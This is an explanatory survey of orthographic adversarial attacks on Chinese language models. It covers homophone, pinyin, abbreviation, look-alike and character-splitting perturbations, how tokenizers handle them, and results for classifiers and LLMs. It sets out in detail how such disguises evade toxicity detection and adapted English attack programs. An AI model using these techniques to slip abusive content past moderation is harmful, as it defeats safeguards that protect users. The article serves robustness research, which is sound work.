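# Orthographic attacks on Chinese language models: pinyin substitution, abbreviation and character splitting

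## How does written Chinese work, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

An orthographic attack on a Chinese language model alters the written form of a text so that the model misreads it while people still understand it. The writer may replace a character with one that sounds the same or looks similar, its spelling in Latin letters, the first letter of that spelling, or its own parts written side by side. Chinese internet users already write in some of these ways. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, attribute this to efficiency, expressiveness and group identity, and note that the same changes can help abusive messages evade automatic filters. Researchers write programs that make such changes in bulk to measure how easily a classifier or a large language model makes errors.

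### Characters, components and words

The character is the basic unit of written Chinese. It normally stands for one syllable and one small piece of meaning, as in 猫 (māo), "cat". Some characters mean nothing on their own, such as the two in 蚯蚓 ("earthworm"). A character contains no letters, so a reader cannot sound out an unfamiliar one. Taft (2026) explains in *Native and non-native lexical processing in Mandarin* that children have to memorise the pronunciation of each character. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) count about 3,500 characters in common use and some 13,000 in all.

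Most Chinese characters are made of components, which are made of strokes. Many papers call components "radicals". *The "Dogs' Catching Mice" conjecture in Chinese phonogram processing* gives examples with 口 ("mouth"), 贝 ("shell") and 门 ("door"), simple characters that also serve as components. Placing 口 above 贝 makes 员 ("member"), placing it to the left of 贝 makes 呗 ("to chant"), and placing it inside 门 makes 问 ("to ask"). Since modern text usually runs from left to right, characters whose components are side by side stay most legible when split. For example, Yang and colleagues split 树 ("tree") into the three characters 木又寸, which together still look much like the original.

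Some components cannot stand alone as characters. *The ND250 indexes a visual–orthographic familiarity effect in visual word recognition* classes 彳 as a non-character because skilled readers today know neither its sound nor its meaning. In 河 (hé, "river"), the left side hints at water and the right side, 可 (kě), hints at the sound, but components do not spell out a pronunciation as letters do. According to Taft, only a small percentage of characters sound exactly like the component that hints at their pronunciation.

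A Chinese word usually has one to four characters, but the share of each length depends on whether one counts different words or every word in running text. *LexCHI*, a Chinese vocabulary test, draws on a list of 99,121 different words from subtitles and reports that 5.4% of them have one character, 46.2% have two, 24.7% three and 12.0% four. Short words make up more of running text because they recur often. Of the 10,117 words in the *Hong Kong Corpus of Chinese Sentence and Passage Reading*, 46.3% have one character and 50.4% have two.

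Written Chinese is, as *Linguistic emergence from a networks approach* puts it, a continuous stream of characters. Nothing marks where one word ends and the next begins, so a program that works with words must first divide the text into them, a step called segmentation. *New Perspectives on Serialism and Parallelism in Oculomotor Control During Reading* reports that native readers asked to put slashes between the words of a sentence often divide the same sentence differently. Programs that attack Chinese models also have to deal with word boundaries. *Expanding Scope* (2023), which adapts attacks on English text to Chinese, first segments each text with a tool called Jieba to avoid replacing only part of a longer word.

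Careless changes to a Chinese word tend to destroy its meaning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), whose program *Argot* generates altered Chinese texts, give the example of 不好 ("bad"), which becomes 好 ("good") when 不 ("not") is deleted. An attacker who wants to keep the meaning therefore needs replacements that preserve something readers can recognize, and the two obvious candidates are how a character looks and how it sounds.

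### Pinyin, tones and typing

Pinyin is the standard spelling of Mandarin syllables in Latin letters. China adopted it in 1958, and children there learn it when they start learning to read. A mark over the vowel shows the tone, the pitch pattern that distinguishes otherwise identical syllables. Mandarin has four tones. For example, māo (level tone) means "cat", máo (rising tone) means "hair", and mào (falling tone) means "cap".

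Chinese has far fewer syllables than characters. Qian and colleagues count about 418 syllables, or 1,298 when tones are distinguished, for the 3,500 common characters. That is roughly eight common characters per syllable ignoring tone, and nearly three counting it. The characters are spread unevenly across syllables. More than twenty are pronounced jiā, including 家 ("family"), 加 ("plus") and 佳 ("good"), while 丢 (diū) has no homophone in any tone.

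A replacement with the right letters but the wrong tone may trouble readers less than expected. Taft describes an experiment in which native speakers saw two characters, one after the other, and judged whether they were pronounced the same. Participants were wrong 27.8% of the time when the characters differed only in tone, as 区 (qū) and 去 (qù) do, and 5.2% of the time when only the vowel differed. Reading the characters aloud raised the error rates to 43.1% and 9.3%. The experiment tested isolated characters rather than altered sentences, but the results help explain why programs that look for homophones can often ignore tone.

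Typing gives readers a second reason to tolerate wrong characters. *Internet use predicts Chinese character spelling performance of junior high school students* describes pinyin input as two steps, typing the sound and then selecting the character. The software lists candidates, which modern versions rank by context and past use, and most versions do not require tones. Many also accept first letters alone, so typing "yyh" brings up 音乐会 (yīnyuèhuì, "concert"). Latin spellings and initials are therefore familiar to Chinese readers, who type them to produce characters.

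A user who picks the wrong candidate produces text that sounds right but has the wrong meaning. *Spelling Error Correction with Soft-Masked BERT* (2020) reports that about 80% of Chinese spelling errors are homophones and attributes this to pinyin typing. In *Visually and Phonologically Similar Characters in Incorrect Chinese Words*, Liu, Lai and colleagues traced 76% of 4,100 wrongly written words to similarity of sound. In *CSCD-NS* (Hu, Meng and Zhou, 2022), a collection of 40,000 sentences from the social platform Weibo, over 97% of the errors had the same pronunciation as the correct text or one that differed by a single letter of pinyin.

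Zhang and colleagues see this familiarity as the main reason a sentence stays readable when a homophone is substituted. The Weibo data only partly support this. Input software favours candidates that fit the context, so native speakers' typos tend to be plausible, and in 49.4% of cases the wrong word is a real Chinese word. One post had 效力与 instead of 效力于 ("play for"). Hu and colleagues contrast this with a learner's error, 错勿 for 错误 ("mistake"), which sounds right but would be hard for a native speaker to produce with modern software. A program that picks homophones at random will generate many errors of the second kind, which readers can still sound out but have not met as everyday typos.

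### One sentence in five altered forms

Su, Shi and colleagues (2022), who trained the Chinese language model *RoCBert* to withstand such changes, illustrate them with a harmless sentence about the basketball player Kobe Bryant: "Kobe's spirit is worth studying forever." Kobe is written 科比 (kē bǐ), two characters that imitate the English sound. The table shows their examples, plus a pinyin abbreviation constructed on the same pattern. The last column gives the perturbation rate, the share of the sentence's eleven characters that each change affects.

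| Form | Text | Change | Perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 科比的精神值得永远学习 | none | 0% |
| Homophone replacement | 克比的精神值得永远学习 | 科 (kē) becomes 克 (kè) | 9% |
| Full-pinyin replacement | kebi的精神值得永远学习 | 科比 becomes its pinyin, without tones | 18% |
| Pinyin abbreviation (constructed example) | kb的精神值得永远学习 | 科比 becomes its two initials | 18% |
| Character splitting | 禾斗匕匕的精神值得永远学习 | 科 becomes 禾斗, 比 becomes 匕匕 | 18% |
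| Similar-shape replacement | 科此的精神值得永远学习 | 比 becomes 此 | 9% |

Foreign names are easy to alter by sound because their characters carry no meaning that a homophone could spoil. *Learning from Mistakes* (2024) includes abbreviation among its Chinese perturbations, along with full pinyin and character splitting. Abbreviations are harder to read because initials drop most of the sound, and "kb" could just as well stand for 课本 (kèběn, "textbook"). Yang and colleagues point out that "sr" can stand for either 生日 (shēng rì, "birthday") or a phrase that means killing someone, so readers can only tell which is meant from the context.

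Attackers can also combine changes. Su and colleagues convert the name to pinyin and then replace a letter with a digit, which gives "keb1". Other perturbations in the literature include synonyms, reordered characters, emoji, and traditional characters in place of the simplified ones used in mainland China.

### The attack as a formal problem

Zhang and colleagues define the task using a classifier, a function f that assigns each text x one label y from a fixed set, so that f(x) = y. A program that sorts product reviews, for example, might use the labels "positive" and "negative". An adversarial perturbation turns x into a new text x′ that gets a different label but that readers still take to mean the same as x. An untargeted attack succeeds if the new label is any wrong one, so that f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label s other than y in advance and needs f(x′) = s.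 The two kinds of attack are the same when there are only two labels, so Zhang and colleagues tested targeted attacks on news articles with five possible topics.

The definition also covers large language models, which produce text rather than labels. Yang and colleagues prompted each model to judge whether a sentence was toxic and to mark toxic sentences with a "1". In this case, f is the model together with its prompt.

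No formula can check the condition about readers, so researchers ask people. Zhang and colleagues showed 50 altered texts to 25 native speakers, of whom 84% found the texts readable and 91% gave them the same label as the originals. However, the volunteers saw each altered text next to its original, which makes it much easier to understand than it would be alone. Yang and colleagues had annotators rate readability from 1 to 5. On average, full pinyin scored 4.4, homophones 4.2, similar shapes 3.7, and abbreviation and splitting 3.5 each. These averages exclude every sentence that scored below 3, so they somewhat overstate how readable the altered texts were.

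What an attacker can do depends on their access to the target model. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits texts and sees only the output, typically a label and a confidence score. In a white-box attack, the attacker also sees the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how strongly and in which direction each part of the input affects the output. Zhang and colleagues chose the black-box setting as more practical because companies usually retrain or adjust a public model before using it. That assumption is fair for commercial services but weaker for open models that people download and run unchanged. Ordinary users can disguise a message without any model, using only their knowledge of Chinese.

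Two numbers normally describe the outcome of an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the model's answer changes as intended, and the perturbation rate is the share of characters changed. The success rate means little without the perturbation rate, because replacing every character would fool any model but make the text unreadable. There is no agreed limit on the perturbation rate. Su and colleagues settled on an average of 15% of characters, the most they found harmless to reading in manual checks, whereas Yang and colleagues accepted an average of 28%. Averages from different papers are not always comparable, since Zhang and colleagues compute theirs over successful attacks only.

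Studies of abusive content often report the detection rate instead, which is the share of harmful texts that the model correctly flags. A low detection rate on altered texts suggests that the attack worked, but it needs to be compared with the rate on the originals, because the model would have missed some of those anyway. A high rate can also be misleading, since a model that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Studies therefore also need to report how many harmless texts the model flags by mistake.

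Most of the experiments test sentiment classification, news topic classification or abusive-content detection. For sentiment, Zhang and colleagues used about 31,700 reviews of hotels, books and electronics. Abusive-content detection is the task where people have a motive to carry out the attack themselves. In a sample of user messages from an online conversation platform, Su and colleagues found about 2,000 toxic ones, 90% of them disguised in some way. They also tested their own perturbations on other tasks. Sentiment often depends on a single word, and accuracy fell sharply when that word changed. Accuracy fell much less on news titles and question matching, which Su and colleagues attribute to the sentence as a whole mattering more in those tasks.

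## Why do models misread text that Chinese readers understand?

A reader looking at a Chinese character sees its shape and usually knows its sound, but a language model receives neither. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with the arbitrary number assigned to it in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses each number to look up an embedding and works only with embeddings from then on.

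A model learns its embeddings by predicting tokens from the surrounding text, so tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. 东 (dōng, "east") should therefore end up close to 西 (xī, "west") but not to 冬 (dōng, "winter"), which sounds exactly the same. Models can still learn how characters sound and look from dictionaries, textbooks and web pages that describe them, so Wu and Yan (2026) go too far in *CNM-BERT* when they argue that larger models and more data cannot recover the sound and shape information lost when text is converted to embeddings. But a model has to retrieve this knowledge, whereas a reader can see a character's shape directly.

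### One word in three tokenizers

The table shows how three kinds of tokenizer divide 明天 (míngtiān, "tomorrow"). A character tokenizer makes each Chinese character one token and splits Latin text into pieces of words. The Chinese versions of BERT, a 2018 Google language model that many classifiers are built on, work this way. A subword tokenizer also has single tokens for frequent sequences of characters, including whole words. A byte-level tokenizer starts from the bytes in which computers store text, three for each common Chinese character and one for each unaccented Latin letter. The character and subword divisions are illustrative, because vocabularies differ, but the byte counts are exact.

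| Form | Text | Character tokenizer | Subword tokenizer | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 明天 | 明 · 天 | 明天 | 6 |
| Homophone replacement | 名天 | 名 · 天 | 名 · 天 | 6 |
| Full-pinyin replacement | mingtian | ming · tian | ming · tian | 8 |
| Pinyin abbreviation | mt | mt | mt | 2 |
| Character splitting | 日月天 | 日 · 月 · 天 | 日月 · 天 | 9 |

Many large language models combine the last two methods. They start from bytes and merge frequent sequences into larger tokens, so a common word may be a single token, while a rare character may take two or three.

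The homophone 名 ("name") is so common that its embedding is well trained, so the model gets a clear signal with the wrong meaning. The bytes don't link the two characters either, since computers store 明 as 230, 152, 142 and 名 as 229, 144, 141, with no number in common. Splitting 明 into 日 ("sun") and 月 ("moon") also produces valid tokens, which together form a word meaning "sun and moon". The tokens don't show that the two characters look like 明 when placed side by side. The abbreviation "mt" loses the most information. It is ambiguous even to readers, and in English text it can also stand for "mount".

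Some changes produce a character that is missing from the model's vocabulary, and a character tokenizer replaces every such character with the same "unknown" token. Wu and Yan show the effect by training models to name a character's layout, such as side by side or top to bottom. A Chinese version of BERT scored 88.6 out of 100 on an ordinary test set but 12.4 on characters missing from its vocabulary, since it received the same token for all of them. Byte-level tokenizers avoid this problem because they can represent any character as a sequence of bytes. Unknown tokens are the smaller danger here, since most homophones and many components are common characters.

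*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how character splitting can change a whole-sentence embedding. Splitting several characters in a short insulting sentence lowered its similarity to the original to 0.67, where identical sentences would score 1. A single example is weak evidence, and the figure is hard to judge without the score of an unrelated sentence for comparison.

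The rest of a sentence can make up for one wrong character, because the layers of a model combine each embedding with those around it. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models*. They trained a small BERT-style model with a character tokenizer to sort news titles into 15 topics, then replaced random characters in the test titles with homophones. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 63.1% when they replaced 7.5% of the characters, to 59.0% at 15%, to 38.3% at 30% and to 25.2% at 37.5%. The drop probably steepens because each replacement also removes context the model needs to make sense of the others.

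### When one character breaks the words around it

A changed character also creates an unfamiliar word, which is a further problem for models that work with whole words. *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the extended account of Argot, notes that segmentation has trouble with unfamiliar words.

The constructed sentence 我们明天上午见 ("see you tomorrow morning") divides into 我们 / 明天 / 上午 / 见. If 名 replaces 明, the program may instead produce 我们 / 名 / 天上 / 午 / 见, because 名天 is not in the dictionary but 天上 ("in the sky") is. This division loses both "tomorrow" and "morning". A program that weighs word frequencies may still find 上午 ("morning"), but it also loses 明天 ("tomorrow").

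A word-based model looks up each of these pieces, so it receives several wrong or unknown words. A character-based model receives seven tokens, six of them unchanged. Its layers still have to work out which characters belong together, but no earlier step has already grouped them incorrectly.

Si and colleagues also added segmentation to three tokenizers, and average accuracy over seven tasks changed by between −0.30 and +0.16 points. Leaving segmentation out therefore has almost no effect on average accuracy and removes a weakness.

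Subword tokenizers have a milder version of the problem, since they no longer produce the token for 明天 when either character changes. In the news test with 22.5% of characters replaced, the subword model scored 48.7% and the character model 50.9%. The subword model was slightly ahead at the same replacement rate on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. However, its tokenizer had few multi-character tokens and shortened long texts by only 12%, so the comparison is weak evidence about models with much larger vocabularies.

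### How readers recover the meaning

In *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tracked the eye movements of 32 students who read 64 sentences. Each sentence contained a two-character word whose first character was correct, lacked a stroke, or had been replaced by a look-alike or by a homophone that looked different. For example, 项链 (xiàngliàn, "necklace") became 顶链 with a look-alike and 像链 with a homophone. The students did not know some sentences would contain errors.

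| First character of the word | Total time on the word | Time on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 336 ms | 2,581 ms |
| Missing stroke | 415 ms | 2,679 ms |
| Look-alike | 553 ms | 2,914 ms |
| Homophone | 603 ms | 3,021 ms |

The students answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly, but a single homophone added 440 milliseconds, or 17%, to the time they took to read a sentence. Much of the extra time on the word came from rereading it. Other native speakers who saw only the beginning of the sentence guessed the intended word just 2.2% of the time, so the students must have relied on the homophone and on what followed it.

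The changes were mild, affecting about one character in twenty. The 98% also includes sentences without errors, and only a third of the sentences had a question, so the figure doesn't measure how often readers missed an altered word.

The look-alikes slowed readers less than the homophones did, although Yang and colleagues' annotators found homophones easier to understand. These results need not conflict, because the annotators judged sentences with several changed characters and had time to sound them out, whereas the experiment measured the speed of ordinary silent reading. Researchers also disagree about how early sound affects reading. In the eye-movement data, sound seems to have a late and weak effect, while *Parafoveal Processing in Chinese Sentence Reading* reports that readers pick up the sound of a component early, before they look directly at the character.

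Wang and colleagues showed two annotators split characters without any surrounding sentence and asked them to identify the originals. The annotators were right 99.1% of the time. The researchers had already discarded splits they considered unrecognizable, so this figure applies to well-chosen splits rather than to any split a program might generate.

### Giving homophones the same code

If models misread homophones because tokens don't encode pronunciation, one remedy is to build tokens from pronunciation. Si and colleagues do this with sub-character tokenization, which replaces each character with a short code for its pronunciation or shape, then builds a subword vocabulary from the codes. In the pinyin version, the code for 明 contains the letters "ming", a mark for the second tone and a separator, normally with an index number to tell homophones apart. One variant leaves out the index,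 so 明 and 名 share a code and the model receives the same input for 明天 and 名天.

In the news test, this variant scored 63.3% whether Si and colleagues replaced none of the characters or 37.5% of them. The score stayed the same because the homophones left the model's input unchanged, not because the model had learned to cope with them.

Merging homophones also discards information, but accuracy on unaltered text changed little. Compared with the character tokenizer, it was 0.8 points lower for news titles, 0.5 points lower for sentence pairs and 0.5 points higher for reading comprehension. Context evidently resolves most of the ambiguity in these tasks, much as it does in spoken Chinese. The method also reduces computation. A small set of codes can spell all the rare characters, which leaves room in the vocabulary for words and phrases. Long app descriptions shrank from an average of 289 tokens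 to 175, and fine-tuning on them took 31% less time.

The protection is narrow, however:

- The version that keeps the index numbers was no more robust than ordinary tokenizers. With 30% of characters replaced, it scored 30.7%, below the character tokenizer's 38.3%.
- The codes include tones, so replacing 科 (kē) with 克 (kè), as in the example about Kobe Bryant, still changes the input.
- Splitting gets through as well, because 日月 has the code for "rì yuè" and not for "míng".

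Si and colleagues also tested the indexed version on real errors, made by speech-recognition software transcribing people with different accents. About 30% of the characters were wrong. Accuracy at recognizing questions with the same meaning fell from 73.2% to 45.2%, nearly as much as with a character tokenizer, where it fell from 73.0% to 44.1%.

A chatbot must also write characters, and a code shared by several characters does not determine which one to write. Wu and Yan point out that Si and colleagues themselves consider the method unsuitable for open-ended generation. Other researchers keep the ordinary tokens and supply sound and shape as extra input.

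### What models know about sound

Large language models have learned a good deal about pronunciation from text alone. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) asked models for the pinyin of 5,345 characters with only one pronunciation, and the models generally did better than people. The models had more difficulty using this knowledge to recognize a disguised word. The researchers replaced the characters in 1,098 four-character idioms with homophones, so that 人杰地灵 (rénjié dìlíng, roughly "a great place produces great people") became the meaningless 仁截帝聆, and asked each model for the original idiom. In separate tests, they asked for the pinyin of the altered string and for the idiom that matches a given pinyin spelling.

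| Model | Altered string to pinyin | Pinyin to idiom | Altered string to idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.5% | 95.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 94.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.6% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |

People scored close to 100%, although only three students took part. GPT-4o could do each half of the task almost perfectly, so it would score about 94% in two steps, but it scored only 62% in one. Yue and colleagues attribute this gap to the training text, which often gives a word together with its pinyin but almost never with a random string of homophones. They argue that the model therefore forms no direct link between the word and the homophones, and has to go through the pronunciation.

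DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers and can take that route explicitly. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, which recovered 56.3% of the idioms with such reasoning turned on and 15.2% with it off. But the test instructions told the models to look for a homophone. A model that checks ordinary messages gets no such hint and may never try that route.

Noticing that something is wrong is easier than working out what the writer meant. In a second task, which used puns in full sentences, GPT-4o identified the punning word 97.6% of the time but the intended word only 71.2%.

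Ji, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, tested models' knowledge of each part of a syllable separately. They gave 17 models pairs of statements, one true and one false, each saying that two characters sound the same. Guessing would score 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest model, scored 98.4% when the pronunciations of the characters in the false statement had nothing in common, and over 90% when they differed only in the initial consonant or only in the rest of the syllable. When they differed only in tone, it scored 72.7%, and the Qwen2.5 base models scored between 51% and 56%.

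Ji and colleagues call tone differences "extremely easy for humans" but tested no people. The native speakers in Taft's experiment made errors on pairs that differ in tone about as often as DeepSeek did, though the tasks differed. Weak tone knowledge is also unlikely to explain why models misread homophones, because a model that cannot tell kē from kè should, if anything, connect 克 (kè) with 科 (kē) more easily.

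Models also did worse when the characters in the false pair occurred together more often than those in the true pair, which suggests that their answers depend partly on familiarity instead of sound. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), a competition for models trained on limited data, therefore matches the characters in its homophone tests by frequency.

Ji and colleagues then looked inside two of the models. Simple classifiers could identify a character's tone from its embedding alone, even though the same models did badly on tone. Information about the consonant and the rest of the syllable became much clearer in later layers. The researchers also altered the internal values of Qwen2.5-7B to push its answers towards a different sound, which worked about three times as well for initial consonants as for tones. A model can therefore hold information about sound in a form that has little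 influence on what it writes.

### What models know about character structure

Models' knowledge of components is patchier. In *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*, Wu, Stratos and Xu (2024) asked models to list a character's components in order, without showing them a picture. For 花 ("flower"), the answer is 艹 and then 化. Claude 3 named the first component correctly for 70.0% of characters but the second for only 5.6%. GPT-4 scored 57.9% and 6.3%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models had read text about components during training. That would fit the higher scores on first components, since dictionaries file each character under one main component, often the first.

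Reading a split character requires the opposite skill, going from the parts to the whole. When Wu and colleagues named the components and their positions, Claude 3 identified the character 40.4% of the time and GPT-4 38.8%. A reader of 日月天 must also work out that 日 and 月 belong together and that 天 is separate.

Later models do better, but they still trailed people in 2025. In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks that included counting, splitting and combining the parts of words and characters. OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1% in Chinese, while people averaged 89.2% across Chinese, English and Korean. Zhao and colleagues blame tokenizers for hiding the structure of characters. But tokenizers also hide the letters of English words, and o3 scored 86.7% in English. Zhao and colleagues also mention that Chinese makes up a smaller share of training text, which could explain part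 of the difference.

Wang and colleagues tried to find where more recent models go wrong. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Chinese posts with split characters or with components replaced by symbols from other scripts. Each model had to copy the text unchanged, write out the intended message and judge whether it was harmful. Depending on how strictly the researchers compared the texts, 17% to 34% of responses first went wrong in copying, 10% to 15% in recovering the message, and 27% to 39% in the final judgement.

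The copying errors may overstate the problem, because a model that corrected the text while copying it would also count as wrong. The altered characters also cannot explain all the errors of judgement, because the models chose the reference label only about 65% of the time even on unaltered text.

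## How do these perturbations differ from attacks on English text?

Most methods for attacking text models come from research on English, and the first attack programs for Chinese borrowed heavily from them. Replacing a word with a synonym works in both languages. Deleting a letter has no Chinese equivalent that reliably preserves meaning, because the smallest unit a writer can delete is a whole character.

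### Three English programs

The English programs TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack all search in much the same way. Each ranks the words of a text by how much the target model's answer depends on them, then changes the most important ones until the answer flips. In a black-box attack, the program can measure importance by removing or masking a word and checking how far the model's confidence falls. If c(x) is the model's confidence in the correct label for the text x, the importance of a word w is

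c(x) − c(x without w).

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses five kinds of change, illustrated with the word "foolish". It can insert a space ("f oolish"), delete an inner letter ("folish"), swap two neighbouring letters ("fooilsh"), replace a letter with a look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard ("fo0lish"), or replace the whole word with a similar one ("silly"). It tries all five on each important word and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most.

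The first four changes exploit the fixed dictionaries that models used at the time. A misspelled word is usually missing from the dictionary, so the model treats it as unknown and loses its meaning. With access to the gradients of three film-review classifiers, TextBugger fooled them 87% to 95% of the time by changing 4% to 7% of the words. Changing a random 10% of the words fooled them less than 3% of the time, so much of the attack's success comes from the ranking. Online workers gave 94.9% of the altered texts the original label, against 95.5% for unaltered texts, and noticed only 30% of the inserted errors.

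A spelling checker reduced TextBugger's success rate against five sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial services, from 70–100% to 21–32%. But it corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, which contain no misspelling.

TextFooler, the program presented by Jin, Jin and colleagues in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), replaces words with near-synonyms instead of misspelling them. It collects up to 50 candidates for each important word and keeps those with the same part of speech. It then discards any that move the embedding of the whole sentence too far from the original. In one film review, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances". Changing 6.1% of the words in film reviews cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. Some replacements fit only another sense of the word, as when "testify" replaced "shows" in a sentence about a man showing someone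 money.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses the language model BERT to propose replacement words that fit the surrounding sentence. BERT learns by filling gaps in text, but the attack leaves the original word in place when it collects proposals, because a gap in "I like the ..." could hold "dog" as easily as "cat". The attack reduced accuracy on film reviews to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words. On news topics, it reduced accuracy to 10.6% by changing 15.4% of the words, while TextFooler reduced it to 12.5% by changing 22.0%.

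A substitute word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning. BERT doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, so Li, Ma and colleagues used a dictionary to filter out antonyms in sentiment tasks. When people judged whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy fell from 90% on the original texts to 70% on the altered ones. Some of the model's errors on that task may therefore have been reasonable responses to a changed sentence. For example, one altered text said that "many" rooms had balconies where the original said "some".

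TextFooler and TextBugger remain standard tests. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) still uses them, partly because TextAttack, a widely used software library for such experiments, offers few methods newer than 2021.

### Which changes carry over to Chinese?

In their extended account of Argot, Liu and colleagues review TextBugger's five operations and keep two in adapted form, swapping and word replacement. They add homophone replacement, similar-shape replacement and character splitting, the last of which they compare to inserting a space into an English word. The table extends the comparison to sound spellings and initials. The English examples in those rows are invented, as are several of the Chinese ones.

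| English change | English example | Nearest Chinese change | Chinese example | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | foolish → folish | Delete a character | 不好 ("bad") → 好 ("good") | Poorly, because a unit of meaning disappears |
| Swap two letters | foolish → fooilsh | Swap two characters in a word | 明天 ("tomorrow") → 天明 ("daybreak") | Partly, because the result may be another word |
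| Insert a space | foolish → f oolish | Character splitting | 明天 → 日月天 | Partly, because only some characters split legibly |
| Use a look-alike symbol | foolish → fo0lish | Similar-shape replacement | 科比 → 科此 | Yes, with far more look-alikes to choose from |
| Use a near-synonym | foolish → silly | Use a near-synonym | 今天 → 今日 (both "today") | Yes, once the program has found the word boundaries |
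| Respell by sound | night → nite | Homophone replacement | 明天 → 名天 | Yes, but the result consists of valid characters |
| Respell by sound | enough → enuff | Full-pinyin replacement | 明天 → mingtian | Yes, and the spelling is standard |
| Shorten to initials | birthday → bd | Pinyin abbreviation | 生日 ("birthday") → sr | Yes, but the result is often ambiguous |

Deletion fails because Chinese words are short. "Folish" keeps six of the seven letters of "foolish", whereas deleting one character from 不好 ("not good") removes half the word. Deleting a component inside a character also fails. Liu and colleagues point out that this produces either a different character or one that does not exist and so cannot be typed. Swapping characters is less harmful in longer words. A reader could probably still recognize 音乐会 ("concert") in 音会乐, but swapping the characters of 明天 ("tomorrow") gives 天明 ("daybreak").

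Chinese typos are also harder to find with a dictionary. An English typo is usually a non-word, so a program can find it by looking up each word. Both characters of 名天 are in any Chinese dictionary, and only their combination is odd. To detect this, a checker must first segment the text into words correctly, and the altered character may disrupt that step. English has a similar problem with "their" and "there", but such cases are the exception. Even a perfect word-level check would miss the many Chinese typos that are real words.

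Splitting a Chinese character is only partly like inserting a space into an English word. Deleting the space in "F oolish" restores the word, but nothing in 日月天, which is 明天 ("tomorrow") with its first character split, shows which characters to join. TextBugger inserts spaces only into short words because a long one might split into two legitimate words. When a Chinese character can be split, its parts are always legitimate characters.

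Chinese has many more look-alikes than English. Liu and colleagues count only three pairs of letters and symbols that TextBugger tried, such as "a" and "@". For Chinese, they used 16,008 pairs of similar characters to train a program that scores resemblance.

English writers also respell words by sound, so Liu and colleagues overstate the difference when they call replacement by sound unique to scripts like Chinese. But the English result is usually a non-word such as "nite", and English has no agreed system for respelling words like the one pinyin provides for Chinese.

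English abbreviations such as "brb" ("be right back") normally take one letter from each word of a familiar phrase. Pinyin abbreviations take one letter from each syllable, so even an ordinary two-character word shrinks to two letters. A similar abbreviation in English would be "bd" for "birthday", which few English readers would recognize without context.

### Characters, words or pieces?

A program that replaces words in English text can use spaces to find them, but Chinese is written without spaces between words, so an equivalent program has to choose whether to replace characters or words. The standard Chinese version of BERT predicts single characters, so using it as BERT-Attack does would change one character at a time and often break up a word.

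In *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2020) instead trained a BERT-style model on sentence-pieces, which are frequent character sequences that a program finds in raw text without first splitting it into words. Their vocabulary has 60,000 pieces, of which about 9% are single characters, 44% have two characters and most of the rest have three or four. For 今天 ("today"), the model can propose the synonym 今日, the longer 今天的 ("today's") or the shorter 今 ("now"). The attack masks each piece of a text in turn to rank the pieces by importance, then tries 12 candidate replacements for each important piece.

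The researchers attacked Chinese BERT classifiers on 200 texts from each of four tasks, which included recognizing emotions in Weibo posts and sorting court decisions. They compared three kinds of substitute: pieces, single characters proposed by the ordinary Chinese BERT, and whole words chosen as in TextFooler. People then judged whether the original label was still right and rated fluency from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over the four tasks. Accuracy before the attacks averaged 84.6%.

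| Unit replaced | Accuracy after attack | Judges' agreement with the label | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 15.3% | 90.5% | 4.1 |
| Word | 16.8% | 91.8% | 4.2 |
| Piece | 19.1% | 93.5% | 4.4 |

Pieces caused the fewest model errors and read best in every task. Accuracy differed between pieces and characters by 8 points on Weibo posts but only 2 to 3.5 points, or four to seven texts, on the other tasks. Li, Shao and colleagues still prefer pieces because anyone can raise the success rate by trying more candidates, although doing so preserves less of the meaning and makes the text less fluent.

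The main argument for pieces is fluency. Discounting each method's successes by the judges' agreement leaves rates of roughly 74% for both characters and words and 72% for pieces, so the advantage of pieces in meaning does not make up for their lower success rate. Agreement on the label is also a loose test of meaning. In one court record, the program changed "injured" to "seriously injured", although the next sentence still described the injury as minor. The label remained correct, but the altered record contradicted itself on a point that matters in law.

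### Synonyms against homophones

*Expanding Scope* tests English-style and Chinese-specific replacements within the same attack program. After segmentation, the program ranks words by replacing each with an "unknown" token, then tries one of four kinds of replacement:

- **Synonyms** come from HowNet, a Chinese lexical database that describes each word by small units of meaning. The program takes the five words closest to the original.
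- **Language-model suggestions** come from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that can propose Chinese words of several characters.
- **Homophones** are random characters with the same pinyin.
- **Similar shapes** are random characters that share a component with the original.

A fifth version combines all four. The program skips function words and never changes the same word twice. An optional check rejects any altered text whose embedding has a similarity of 0.9 or lower to that of the original.

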